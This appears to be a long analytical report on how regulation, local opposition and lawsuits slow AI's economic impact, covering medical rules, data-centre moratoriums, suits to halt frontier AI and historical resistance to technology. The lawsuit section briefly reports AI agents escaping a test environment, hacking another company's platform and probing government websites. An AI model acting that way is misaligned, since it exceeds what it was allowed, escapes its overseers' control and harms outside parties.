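In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system works alone. Utah could do this quickly because it has an office that can waive state rules for AI trials. But a renewal is one of the easiest decisions in medicine, so success would be little evidence of how well AI can make new diagnoses.

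In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed similar restrictions two months earlier. These laws may block a useful treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested a therapy chatbot on 210 adults in 2025, and symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among depressed users. But the comparison group received no treatment, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, which a commercial service may not do.

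### Harm that the rules prevent

Promising drugs often don't work. In Sertkaya's figures, about a third of the drugs that enter Phase 3 never reach an FDA review, even though their earlier results justified a large trial. If companies didn't have to prove that their drugs work, they could sell many of these. In March 2020 the FDA let doctors give hydroxychloroquine to hospital patients with Covid-19 on weak evidence. It withdrew permission in June, and the Recovery trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths.

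Medical AI can also fail. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed the program. When University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. In 2023 an American eating-disorder charity shut down a chatbot that had given users weight-loss advice.

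Proof that a treatment works also has economic value, because doctors and insurers adopt a treatment more readily when they trust it. The case for reform is therefore strongest where delays produce no evidence, as with duplicate paperwork and unclear requirements, and where licensing rules still apply even though AI has matched doctors in a proper trial.

### How much the law slows medicine

Law and politics probably account for about a third of the time and cost of developing a drug (range 20–50%). The share is perhaps 40% in health care itself (range 25–60%), because licensing and payment rules matter more there. As in the other sectors, these figures are judgements.

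Legal requirements add roughly two to four years to the development of a new drug, including time spent on trials that companies would otherwise skip or shorten. A molecule that AI designs today would typically reach patients between 2036 and 2039, so better drug design can add little to economic output before then. The law causes little delay for AI that advises a doctor, but it will probably delay AI that treats patients on its own by five to ten years in most states.

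Even a large improvement in care would raise GDP growth only modestly. Health care and social assistance make up about 7.5% of GDP. If AI made the sector 20% more productive over ten years, and the staff it freed found equally productive work, GDP growth would rise by about 0.14 percentage points a year. Longer lives and less pain would be worth more than that extra output, but GDP mostly excludes them.

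There is about a 75% chance that the FDA will require less evidence or decide faster in 2036 than in 2024, although a drug disaster could reverse the trend. There is perhaps a 60% chance that by then most Americans will live in states that let AI renew routine prescriptions on its own. Rules on AI therapy are more likely to tighten than to loosen over the next few years, because legislators hear about suicides more often than about patients who could not find a therapist.

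## Data centres, lawsuits and public opinion: barriers to AI itself

Rules on housing, energy, transport and medicine limit what people can do with AI. Opponents can also target AI itself by blocking the data centres it runs in or asking courts and legislatures to stop companies from training more powerful models.

A data centre is a building full of computers, and developers usually state its size as the most electricity it can draw. A 50-megawatt (MW) centre at full load uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Companies now plan AI sites of 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more.

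### Why neighbours object

Many residents fear that data centres will raise their power bills. When a utility builds a substation or power line for one, it recovers the cost through its rates, and state regulators decide how much households pay. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who complained that the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility".

Evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when needed, and the price it pays rose about ninefold in its 2024 auction. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that power prices had recently risen less in states where demand grew quickly, because utilities there spread the fixed cost of the grid over more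 sales. New demand probably lowers bills where the grid has spare capacity and raises them where it doesn't.

Data centres' water use is more a local problem than a national one. American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, which the whole country withdraws in under two hours, but a single large site can strain a small town's supply. Operators have promoted closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Critics say even efficient systems can put pressure on supplies at the scale of the biggest AI sites, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Neighbours also dislike the noise of fans and generators and the loss of farmland.

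The benefits to communities vary a great deal. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets nearly a third of its revenue from them. But a typical building employs only about 50 people once finished, and Virginia's sales-tax exemption for the industry cost the state close to $1 billion in the year to June 2023. Secrecy adds to the anger. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that undisclosed project terms and non-disclosure agreements have led to calls for more openness, and that some states have restricted such agreements.

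### Permits and moratoriums

Opponents have the most leverage when a developer needs land rezoned. Large sites are often on farmland, and an elected council or county board has to vote to change the permitted use. Backup generators and on-site gas turbines need air permits, usually from the state, and some sites also need permits for wetlands or stormwater. Any of these decisions can end up in court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for as many as 37 data centres because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

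By October 2026, American cities and counties had adopted more than 300 moratoriums, which let them temporarily stop deciding data centre applications. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reports that most give officials time to write standards, and that developers find hundreds of local governments harder to lobby than a few statehouses.

The terms differ widely:

| Place | Terms of the 2026 moratorium |
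|---|---|
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months from August |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year from June |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months from June |
| Sarasota County, Florida | Sites of 50 MW or more, until at least July 2027 |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 |

Several of these places had no project to stop. Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota, and Harpersville acted after developers approached nearby communities. Large cities have acted too. Seattle's council voted unanimously in June to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, an article by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment.

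New York has the first statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until another agency completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

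The order has large gaps. It does not cover local permits or applications already complete, and projects that need only routine state approvals "still have a clear path forward", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026), but many such requests are speculative, in New York as elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the state has not yet attracted the largest data centres, so the order matters more as a precedent than for the capacity it stops.

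Other states have come close to similar measures. Maine fell one House vote short of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Last summer, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects and a statewide pause on grid connections in Texas, one of the industry's biggest markets. Abbott is a Republican and Hochul is a Democrat, and local moratoriums also cross party lines.

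### Two measures of delay

Estimates of how much construction the opposition has stopped seem to contradict each other. Data Center Watch found that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than half of the large projects it began tracking then. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with a moratorium and concluded in October that only three were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that these three make up about 2.3 of the 21 GW in those areas, while SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new capacity in 2027.

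| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Projects that any local opposition blocked or delayed | Capacity that a moratorium is likely to delay |
| Unit | Announced cost in dollars | Gigawatts |
| What it misses | How long the delay lasts, and whether the developer builds elsewhere | Lost rezoning votes, lawsuits, a pause in Texas, and projects nobody proposed because of the hostility |
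| What it sells | Reports on political risk to projects | Research on chips and data centres |

Converting dollars into gigawatts narrows the gap. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $40 billion with its chips and perhaps $12 billion without them, and announcements don't always make clear whether chips are included. The $68 billion therefore represents between 1.7 and 5.7 GW. For the first half of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted $198 billion in total, the range is 5 to 16 GW. That is still well above 2.3 GW, but it includes projects that will open a few months late and others that will be moved to a neighbouring county.

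SemiAnalysis found that most moratoriums do not affect nearby projects, because they do not cover the site, do not cover the permit the project needs, or do not fit its timeline. A project due in 2027 usually had its main permits before the wave of moratoriums began, so this method is of little use for predicting their effect in 2029 or 2030, when projects now at an early stage would open. The forecast of 38 GW also looks ambitious, because at full load that much capacity would add about 8% to average American electricity use in a single year.

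Both organisations have commercial interests in this debate. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and charged $2,500 for an earlier report, its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025). Its reports are worth more to customers if opposition looks like a serious risk. It also calls the trend a structural shift, although its count of projects fell from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the second, and the number of opposition groups rose only from 833 to 843. SemiAnalysis sells to investors and technology companies. Many of them would like to hear that construction is on schedule, but they would also lose money by relying on overly optimistic forecasts.

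The SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to capacity due by the end of 2027, because it is based on checking whether each project will be late. The Data Center Watch figure is more useful as a warning about later years. Neither figure measures the loss to AI as a whole. If a county rejects a data centre and the developer installs the same chips in another state, the country loses some time and money but not the computing power.

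### Shortages of power and equipment

Many projects would be late even if nobody objected. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle. Developers are still seeking about 600 GW for proposed data centres, and have signed agreements with utilities for only 183 GW. The transformers that connect power stations to the grid take, on average, more than three years to arrive.

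The energy research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that 30–50% of the data centres due that year would open late. Developers had planned to finish 140 projects with a total demand of 16 GW (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition, but did not estimate how much of the delay each caused. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects at the time.

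Even the size of the delay is disputed. In June, SemiAnalysis challenged the popular claim that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace the claim to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets then repeated in stronger terms. The article was about supply chains, so the claim is not evidence of public opposition.

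Local opposition probably accounts for about a fifth (between a tenth and a third) of the delay to American data centres so far. Including the rules on who gets connected to the grid, and in what order, might bring the legal and political share to a third. These figures are judgements, and the two causes overlap, because a developer who can't get a grid connection may install gas turbines, which draw new objections and need another permit.

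### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want to stop the development of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint lists five such practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026): letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means harm to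 the public's health or property.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked another company's platform.

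The plaintiffs ask for two orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) explains. Even if the court granted both orders, the companies could keep selling their existing models, so businesses could continue to adopt AI. The orders would not bind other developers, including those in China.

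No court had ruled by November 13, and no company had filed a response. The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the plaintiffs may meet this requirement. A harder obstacle is that California judges can decline such cases when the remedy would require them to set complex economic policy, as freezing an industry clearly would. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were already doubtful about this kind of case before the nonprofits filed theirs. The suit probably has a less than 3% chance of stopping frontier development for six months or more.

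State governments may have a better chance, because they have more legal powers and can ask for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September it asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge could grant a version of these requests that requires inspections but lets development continue.

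OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after incidents in which its agents probed government websites. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The lawsuits don't seem to have been the reason. Companies that slow down together also take a legal risk. An antitrust suit from September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

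### Polls and the November ballots

Americans are wary of AI in general and more hostile to data centres near their homes. The answers depend on what pollsters ask:

| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, most others equally both |
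| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Gallup, 2026 | Would you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | 71% oppose |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | Do you support a temporary ban on building new data centres? (Ohio only) | 71% support |

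The table paraphrases the questions except where it uses quotation marks. None of the questions measures how much people care. Gallup's 2025 question mentions that safety rules could slow development, but not how that would affect people's incomes. The question about a local data centre doesn't mention tax revenue or jobs, and many people who would oppose one nearby might accept one in the next county. Pew's question is the most neutral and has the longest record. In 2021, only 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited.

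Votes are better evidence of public opinion than polls, because they have consequences. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and took the restrictive side in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. All seven measures in Illinois also went against the industry. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' main concerns.

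These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised against data centres. Some of the measures were advisory, with no legal force. It is less clear how the issue affects elections for office. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres central to his campaign, but Data Center Watch finds limited evidence that the issue decides who wins.

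### Effects on law and spending so far

Public opinion has changed local law quickly, state law in a few places and federal law hardly at all. Congress has not regulated the development of AI, and BAAJA, the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, 2026, left local moratoriums in place. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalty. Local governments have acted first partly because they control land use. Voters who worry about jobs or runaway AI can do little about either at a county meeting except oppose a data centre.

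Opposition has not yet visibly reduced total spending. In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. They have since raised those plans, even as local moratoriums multiplied. These figures are worldwide and include some unrelated projects, so they could hide a modest loss of investment in the United States. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* also concludes that moratoriums will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way.

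If SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 is right, the 2.3 GW at risk equals about three weeks of construction at that year's pace. Opposition ten times as effective would delay construction by about seven months. Either delay is short compared with the years that permits add to a power line or a new drug, but it would affect every industry that uses AI.

The effect of local opposition will probably grow after 2027, when developers need new sites and many of the easiest ones are gone. There is perhaps a one in four chance that this opposition will leave the United States with at least 10% less AI computing capacity in 2030 than it would otherwise have had. Some of that capacity would be built in other countries instead, and American companies could still use it.

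A direct legal limit on training would matter more. There is about a 10% chance that, before the end of 2030, a court or Congress stops American companies from training more capable models for at least six months. Many Democrats in the incoming Congress want to regulate AI, but Trump, who favours rapid development, can veto their bills until January 2029. A serious accident could quickly make such a halt more likely, because most voters already want stricter rules.

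## Whether past resistance stopped new technologies or only delayed them

For centuries, people have tried to stop new technologies, usually to protect their work. The table covers seven well-known cases in which people or laws held a technology back. It also includes automatic telephone switching for comparison, because it spread slowly even though the law did little to stop it.

| Technology | Who resisted, and how | Period | What ended it |
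|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon looms in Germany | Guilds, through imperial and city bans | 1685 to 1765 in Saxony | Mainly competition from places that used the looms |
| Textile machines in England | Luddites, by smashing them | 1811 to 1816 | Soldiers and hangings |
| Threshing machines in England | Farm labourers, by riots and arson | 1830 to 1832 | Soldiers and courts |
| British cotton machinery abroad | Parliament, by banning exports | 1774 to 1843 | Smuggling, then repeal |
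| Cars in Britain | Parliament, through a law meant for steam engines | About 1886 to 1896 | A new law |
| Cargo machinery at US Pacific ports | Dockworkers, through work rules | Mid-1930s to 1960 | Payments and job guarantees |
| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | Campaigners and national governments, by withholding approval | 1998 to the present | Nothing so far |
| Automatic telephone switching in the United States | Little legal resistance | 1889 to 1978 | Better equipment and larger markets |

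### Guilds before the Industrial Revolution

Ribbon weavers' guilds, the associations of craftsmen that controlled who could practise the trade in a town, fought a Dutch loom that let one person weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. The Holy Roman Emperor banned the loom throughout Germany in 1685, and a later emperor renewed the ban in 1719. But a merchant had brought one to Basel in Switzerland around 1670, and the city became a centre of European ribbon-making. Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765.

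In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente explain why guilds resisted new technology in some places and not in others. If towns are far apart, a loom that makes ribbons cheaper mostly takes work from the local weavers, because the same customers buy only a few more ribbons. If towns are close together, cheaper ribbons also attract customers from the next town. The extra sales can make up for the lost work, so the guild has less reason to object.

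Desmet and his colleagues fitted a model of this process to historical data on competition between cities in England and China. The model correctly predicted that England would industrialise nearly two centuries before China. Two countries are too few to prove the theory, and England also had cheap coal and high wages, which made machines more profitable. Some historians also think guilds did more to spread new methods, by training apprentices, than to block them.

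### Luddites and threshing machines

The Luddites began smashing knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The attacks spread in 1812 to Yorkshire, where skilled workers called croppers trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The croppers had first tried to enforce a 1551 act banning the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of the cloth before trimming, but Parliament repealed the act in 1809. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. By one contemporary count, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, so the attacks hardly slowed the spread of the machines.

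Farm labourers had more success. Between 1830 and 1832, they took part in more than 3,000 riots across 45 counties. The riots were named after a fictitious leader, Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, but a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used farm surveys and advertisements in 60 newspapers to locate the machines, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in a parish with a known machine and 13.6% in a parish without one.

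That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but no more unrest than other parishes before that. The soil method implies that each extra machine led to about six more riots, while a simple comparison gives about 0.4. The evidence that machines caused unrest is still convincing, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, partly because the advertisements miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those appear in the advertisements.

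The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government reduced to transportation or prison. It is less clear how long the riots delayed the machines. Caprettini and Voth reported in an early draft (2017) that technology adoption slowed "for decades" in the affected areas, but they left this out of the published version's abstract. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and called the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Cheap labour was another reason for farmers to wait. Steam-powered threshing was common by the 1860s, so the delay was probably about 30 years at most.

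### Britain's export ban and its law on road locomotives

Parliament banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774 to keep foreign competitors from copying it. It also forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Erdil and Besiroglu, citing the historian David Jeremy, report that people smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out of Britain from the 1780s to the 1840s. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843. The export ban may have slowed the spread of cotton machinery a little, but war and cheaper labour also slowed it in continental Europe.

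Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 restricted heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged public roads, to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 but kept the speed limits and the person on foot. Inventors in Germany built the first practical petrol cars in 1885 and 1886, and in Britain the old rules applied to these cars too. Motorists campaigned to change the rules, and in 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

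The rules on road locomotives held back British motoring for about ten years. In 1903, France made about three times as many cars as Britain, partly because France also had better roads and an early group of skilled manufacturers. Within another decade, Britain had a large car industry.

### Paying dockworkers to accept machines

After a strike in 1934, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast gained much control over how employers loaded ships. Their rules limited the weight of each load and required more men than some jobs needed. By the late 1950s, ships had begun to carry cargo in containers, and Harry Bridges, who led the dockworkers' union, decided that it could not resist machines forever.

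In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years, mostly for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income. They also promised not to lay off registered dockworkers because of machines. In return, they could use new equipment and drop many old work rules. Output per hour rose quickly, and employers saved far more than they paid.

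The payments did not settle the matter for good. In 1971 the dockworkers began a 134-day strike, partly over who would pack and unpack containers away from the docks. But they were now fighting over their share of the work and the gains, and containers kept spreading. Few later agreements have fully copied this model, and the Atlantic and Gulf dockworkers won both a large pay rise and their present ban on full automation.

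### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998. Campaigners warned of risks to health and nature, and the mad cow disease scandal had just damaged trust in food regulators. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Approvals for import resumed in 2004, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the moratorium in 2006, but the ruling did little to expand GM farming. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing that a crop is harmful, and more than half of them soon introduced bans. Farmers in the European Union grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

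European resistance to GM crops is the clearest lasting block in the table, at 28 years so far, but it is only partial, because European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Older kinds of GM crop would still face those rules.

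### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889 and offered it to the Bell companies, which became AT&T. They never replied, according to the Richmond Fed, because managers thought human operators gave better service. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

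Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators mainly to how closely their work was tied to the rest of the business. Operators timed calls for billing and helped customers who had the wrong number. Dialling required new handsets, directories and ways of recording costs. Callers were also used to asking for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. Automatic switches saved the most money in big cities, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of customers, reaching about a billion in an area with 45,000 telephones. In small towns, operators remained cheaper for decades.

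The law played a small part in the delay. Regulators had to approve AT&T's prices, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs, but neither stopped the change. Regulation may even have encouraged it, since AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. AT&T's protected monopoly probably slowed the change, because the company had little to fear from the small independent companies that installed Strowger's switch first.

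The dates alone don't show whether resistance caused a delay. Historians who had only them might wrongly blame these 90 years on the operators' union or on Congress. Other delays in the table are as easy to misread. The threshing machine, for example, was 44 years old when the riots began, but for the first half of that time it spread slowly because it was expensive and unreliable.

### What separates a delay from a lasting block

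Competition between jurisdictions ended the bans on ribbon looms and put pressure on Britain's rules for cars. It had much less effect on GM crops, although Europe trades with countries that grow them. European livestock farmers could import GM feed, and tariffs and subsidies protected other farmers from cheaper foreign produce. Competition therefore weakens a restriction most when the product crosses borders and the people who keep the restriction in place lose customers. It is stronger in software and drug research than in housing and hospital care, where it is weak because apartments can't be imported and patients in Boston rarely go to Texas for treatment.

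The size of the gain from a technology also affects whether resistance lasts, but mainly when the gain goes to people who can change the rule. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average, and more in poor countries than in rich ones. European shoppers would hardly have noticed the difference in their food bills. High rents in Los Angeles show that even a much larger gain can fail to remove a barrier if the people who would benefit don't live there yet. AI as a whole may bring enormous gains, but legislators and officials usually decide on one use at a time, and the gain from each may look small.

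Paying the workers who lost out shortened the resistance on the Pacific docks, and the availability of other jobs can also reduce resistance. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. But payment isn't always necessary. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were telephone operators when their city switched to dialling were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. Later generations of young women found other jobs, many of them in offices. The operators did not stop the change despite their losses, perhaps because it came one city at a time and most of them were young.

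Restrictions also last longer when people have a reasonable substitute for what is forbidden. Europeans could eat ordinary maize instead of genetically modified maize, and airline passengers could take subsonic flights during the decades when supersonic flight over the United States was illegal. Voters have less reason to accept a restriction when the alternative is death or a long illness. This is one reason to expect them to tolerate bans on AI therapists longer than a rule that kept a cure for cancer off the market.

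A state's strength is a poor predictor of whether resistance will succeed unless we also know which side the state supports. The British state crushed the Luddites and the Swing rioters for the benefit of owners, but it could not stop workers from taking memorized machine designs abroad. The European Union has easily enforced its rules on genetically modified crops because fields are visible and farmers need seed suppliers. The quick defeats of the early nineteenth century are a poor guide to the present because English labourers in 1830 could not vote, whereas people who now object to data centres or driverless taxis can.

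Seven cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several usually occur together. Barriers seem to last longest when they protect voters, cover something people can't easily import, and leave an acceptable substitute. Housing rules and medical licences fit that description well, but limits on writing software do not.

### Technologies that leave few records

Well-known cases make resistance look weaker than it was. The Luddites became famous because they fought machines that later spread around the world. If opponents stop a technology early, it may never grow into an industry whose history people write, and there may be no way to know how useful it would have been.

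Steam coaches are a partial exception, because Parliament investigated them. In 1831 one service carried about 3,000 passengers between Gloucester and Cheltenham in four months. Opponents spread stones on the road, and the local trusts that maintained the roads sought much higher tolls for steam coaches than for horse-drawn ones. A parliamentary committee reported in favour of steam coaches, but the tolls stayed and investors turned to railways. The coaches were also heavy and unreliable, so it's impossible to say whether lower tolls would have saved them.

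Sometimes there is too little evidence to explain even a long delay. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not open a printing press for Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians still disagree about whether sultans had banned such presses or readers preferred handwritten books. A list of past technologies is therefore not enough to conclude that resistance always fails.

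### Will governments treat AI like nuclear weapons or nuclear power?

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation is unlikely to stop AI from producing explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year. But they acknowledge that governments could find and restrict the largest training runs, at least for some time, because these runs require so much computing. Governments could also ban AI from some work, for instance in hospitals and courts, or interpret copyright so strictly that companies lose much of their training data.

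They give two reasons why such limits would not last. First, a country with better AI could gain great wealth and an overwhelming military advantage, so governments would have strong incentives to cheat on any agreement or refuse to join one. Second, training takes less computing over time. The estimates they cite, from image recognition, suggest that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 180 to 10,000 over ten years. Keeping AI away from everyone would eventually require surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

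Nuclear power shows that regulation can hold back a technology in a rich country, partly by raising its cost. Erdil and Besiroglu instead expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite international controls. The closest historical comparison they find is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which Britain's export ban failed to keep in the country. They admit that there is little historical evidence, since few technologies have been able to raise output tenfold. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* concludes that regulation could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it indefinitely.

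The history of nuclear weapons supports this only in part. Nine countries have them, 81 years after the first test. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Since the main treaty against their spread took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Controls failed to stop the most determined governments but probably discouraged many others. If AI followed that pattern, only a handful of countries would have the most advanced systems.

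Building weapons also requires fewer people to agree than raising economic output does. A government can build a bomb in secret, without customers or the consent of neighbours. AI will raise output in medicine or construction only if thousands of hospitals and builders are allowed to use it. The United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads through the 1980s, even though its utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s. Similarly, a military race could push governments to build powerful AI quickly while medical licensing rules and zoning codes stay as they are.

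*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) also objects that growth fast enough to break through regulatory bottlenecks would require "massive property rights violations" and a change in the whole system of institutions, because existing institutions cannot handle that pace. China grew by about 10% a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, but it started from a much lower level and could copy what richer countries had built. The objection is strong against 30% growth but much weaker against the 4% that would count as economic transformation, since Congress deregulated airlines, trucking and railways within three years without any such upheaval.

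### Banning a technology and leaving old rules in place

Erdil and Besiroglu mostly discuss new restrictions, which somebody would have to pass, then enforce and defend for decades against companies and rival countries. Old rules don't require this effort. The law of 1865 already covered cars, so it held them back without Parliament having to oppose them, until someone organised a majority to change it. A rule that only licensed people may prescribe drugs applies to AI in the same way.

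Cheaper training and foreign rivals also weaken existing rules less than they would weaken a ban on development. If the United States stopped training new models, China could overtake it, and American voters might soon regret the decision. But a better model in China gives Illinois legislators no new reason to repeal their state's ban on AI therapy. That ban also doesn't need an international agreement to work, although residents may quietly use a chatbot for therapy anyway.

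The cases therefore support Erdil and Besiroglu on the development of AI over several decades. There is less than a 5% chance that rich countries will keep a general ban on more capable AI in place for 20 years, barring a catastrophe. The cases offer much less support for the idea that the slow sectors will adopt AI quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, so their argument is compatible with long delays, such as rules that would keep AI from treating patients on its own until the late 2040s.

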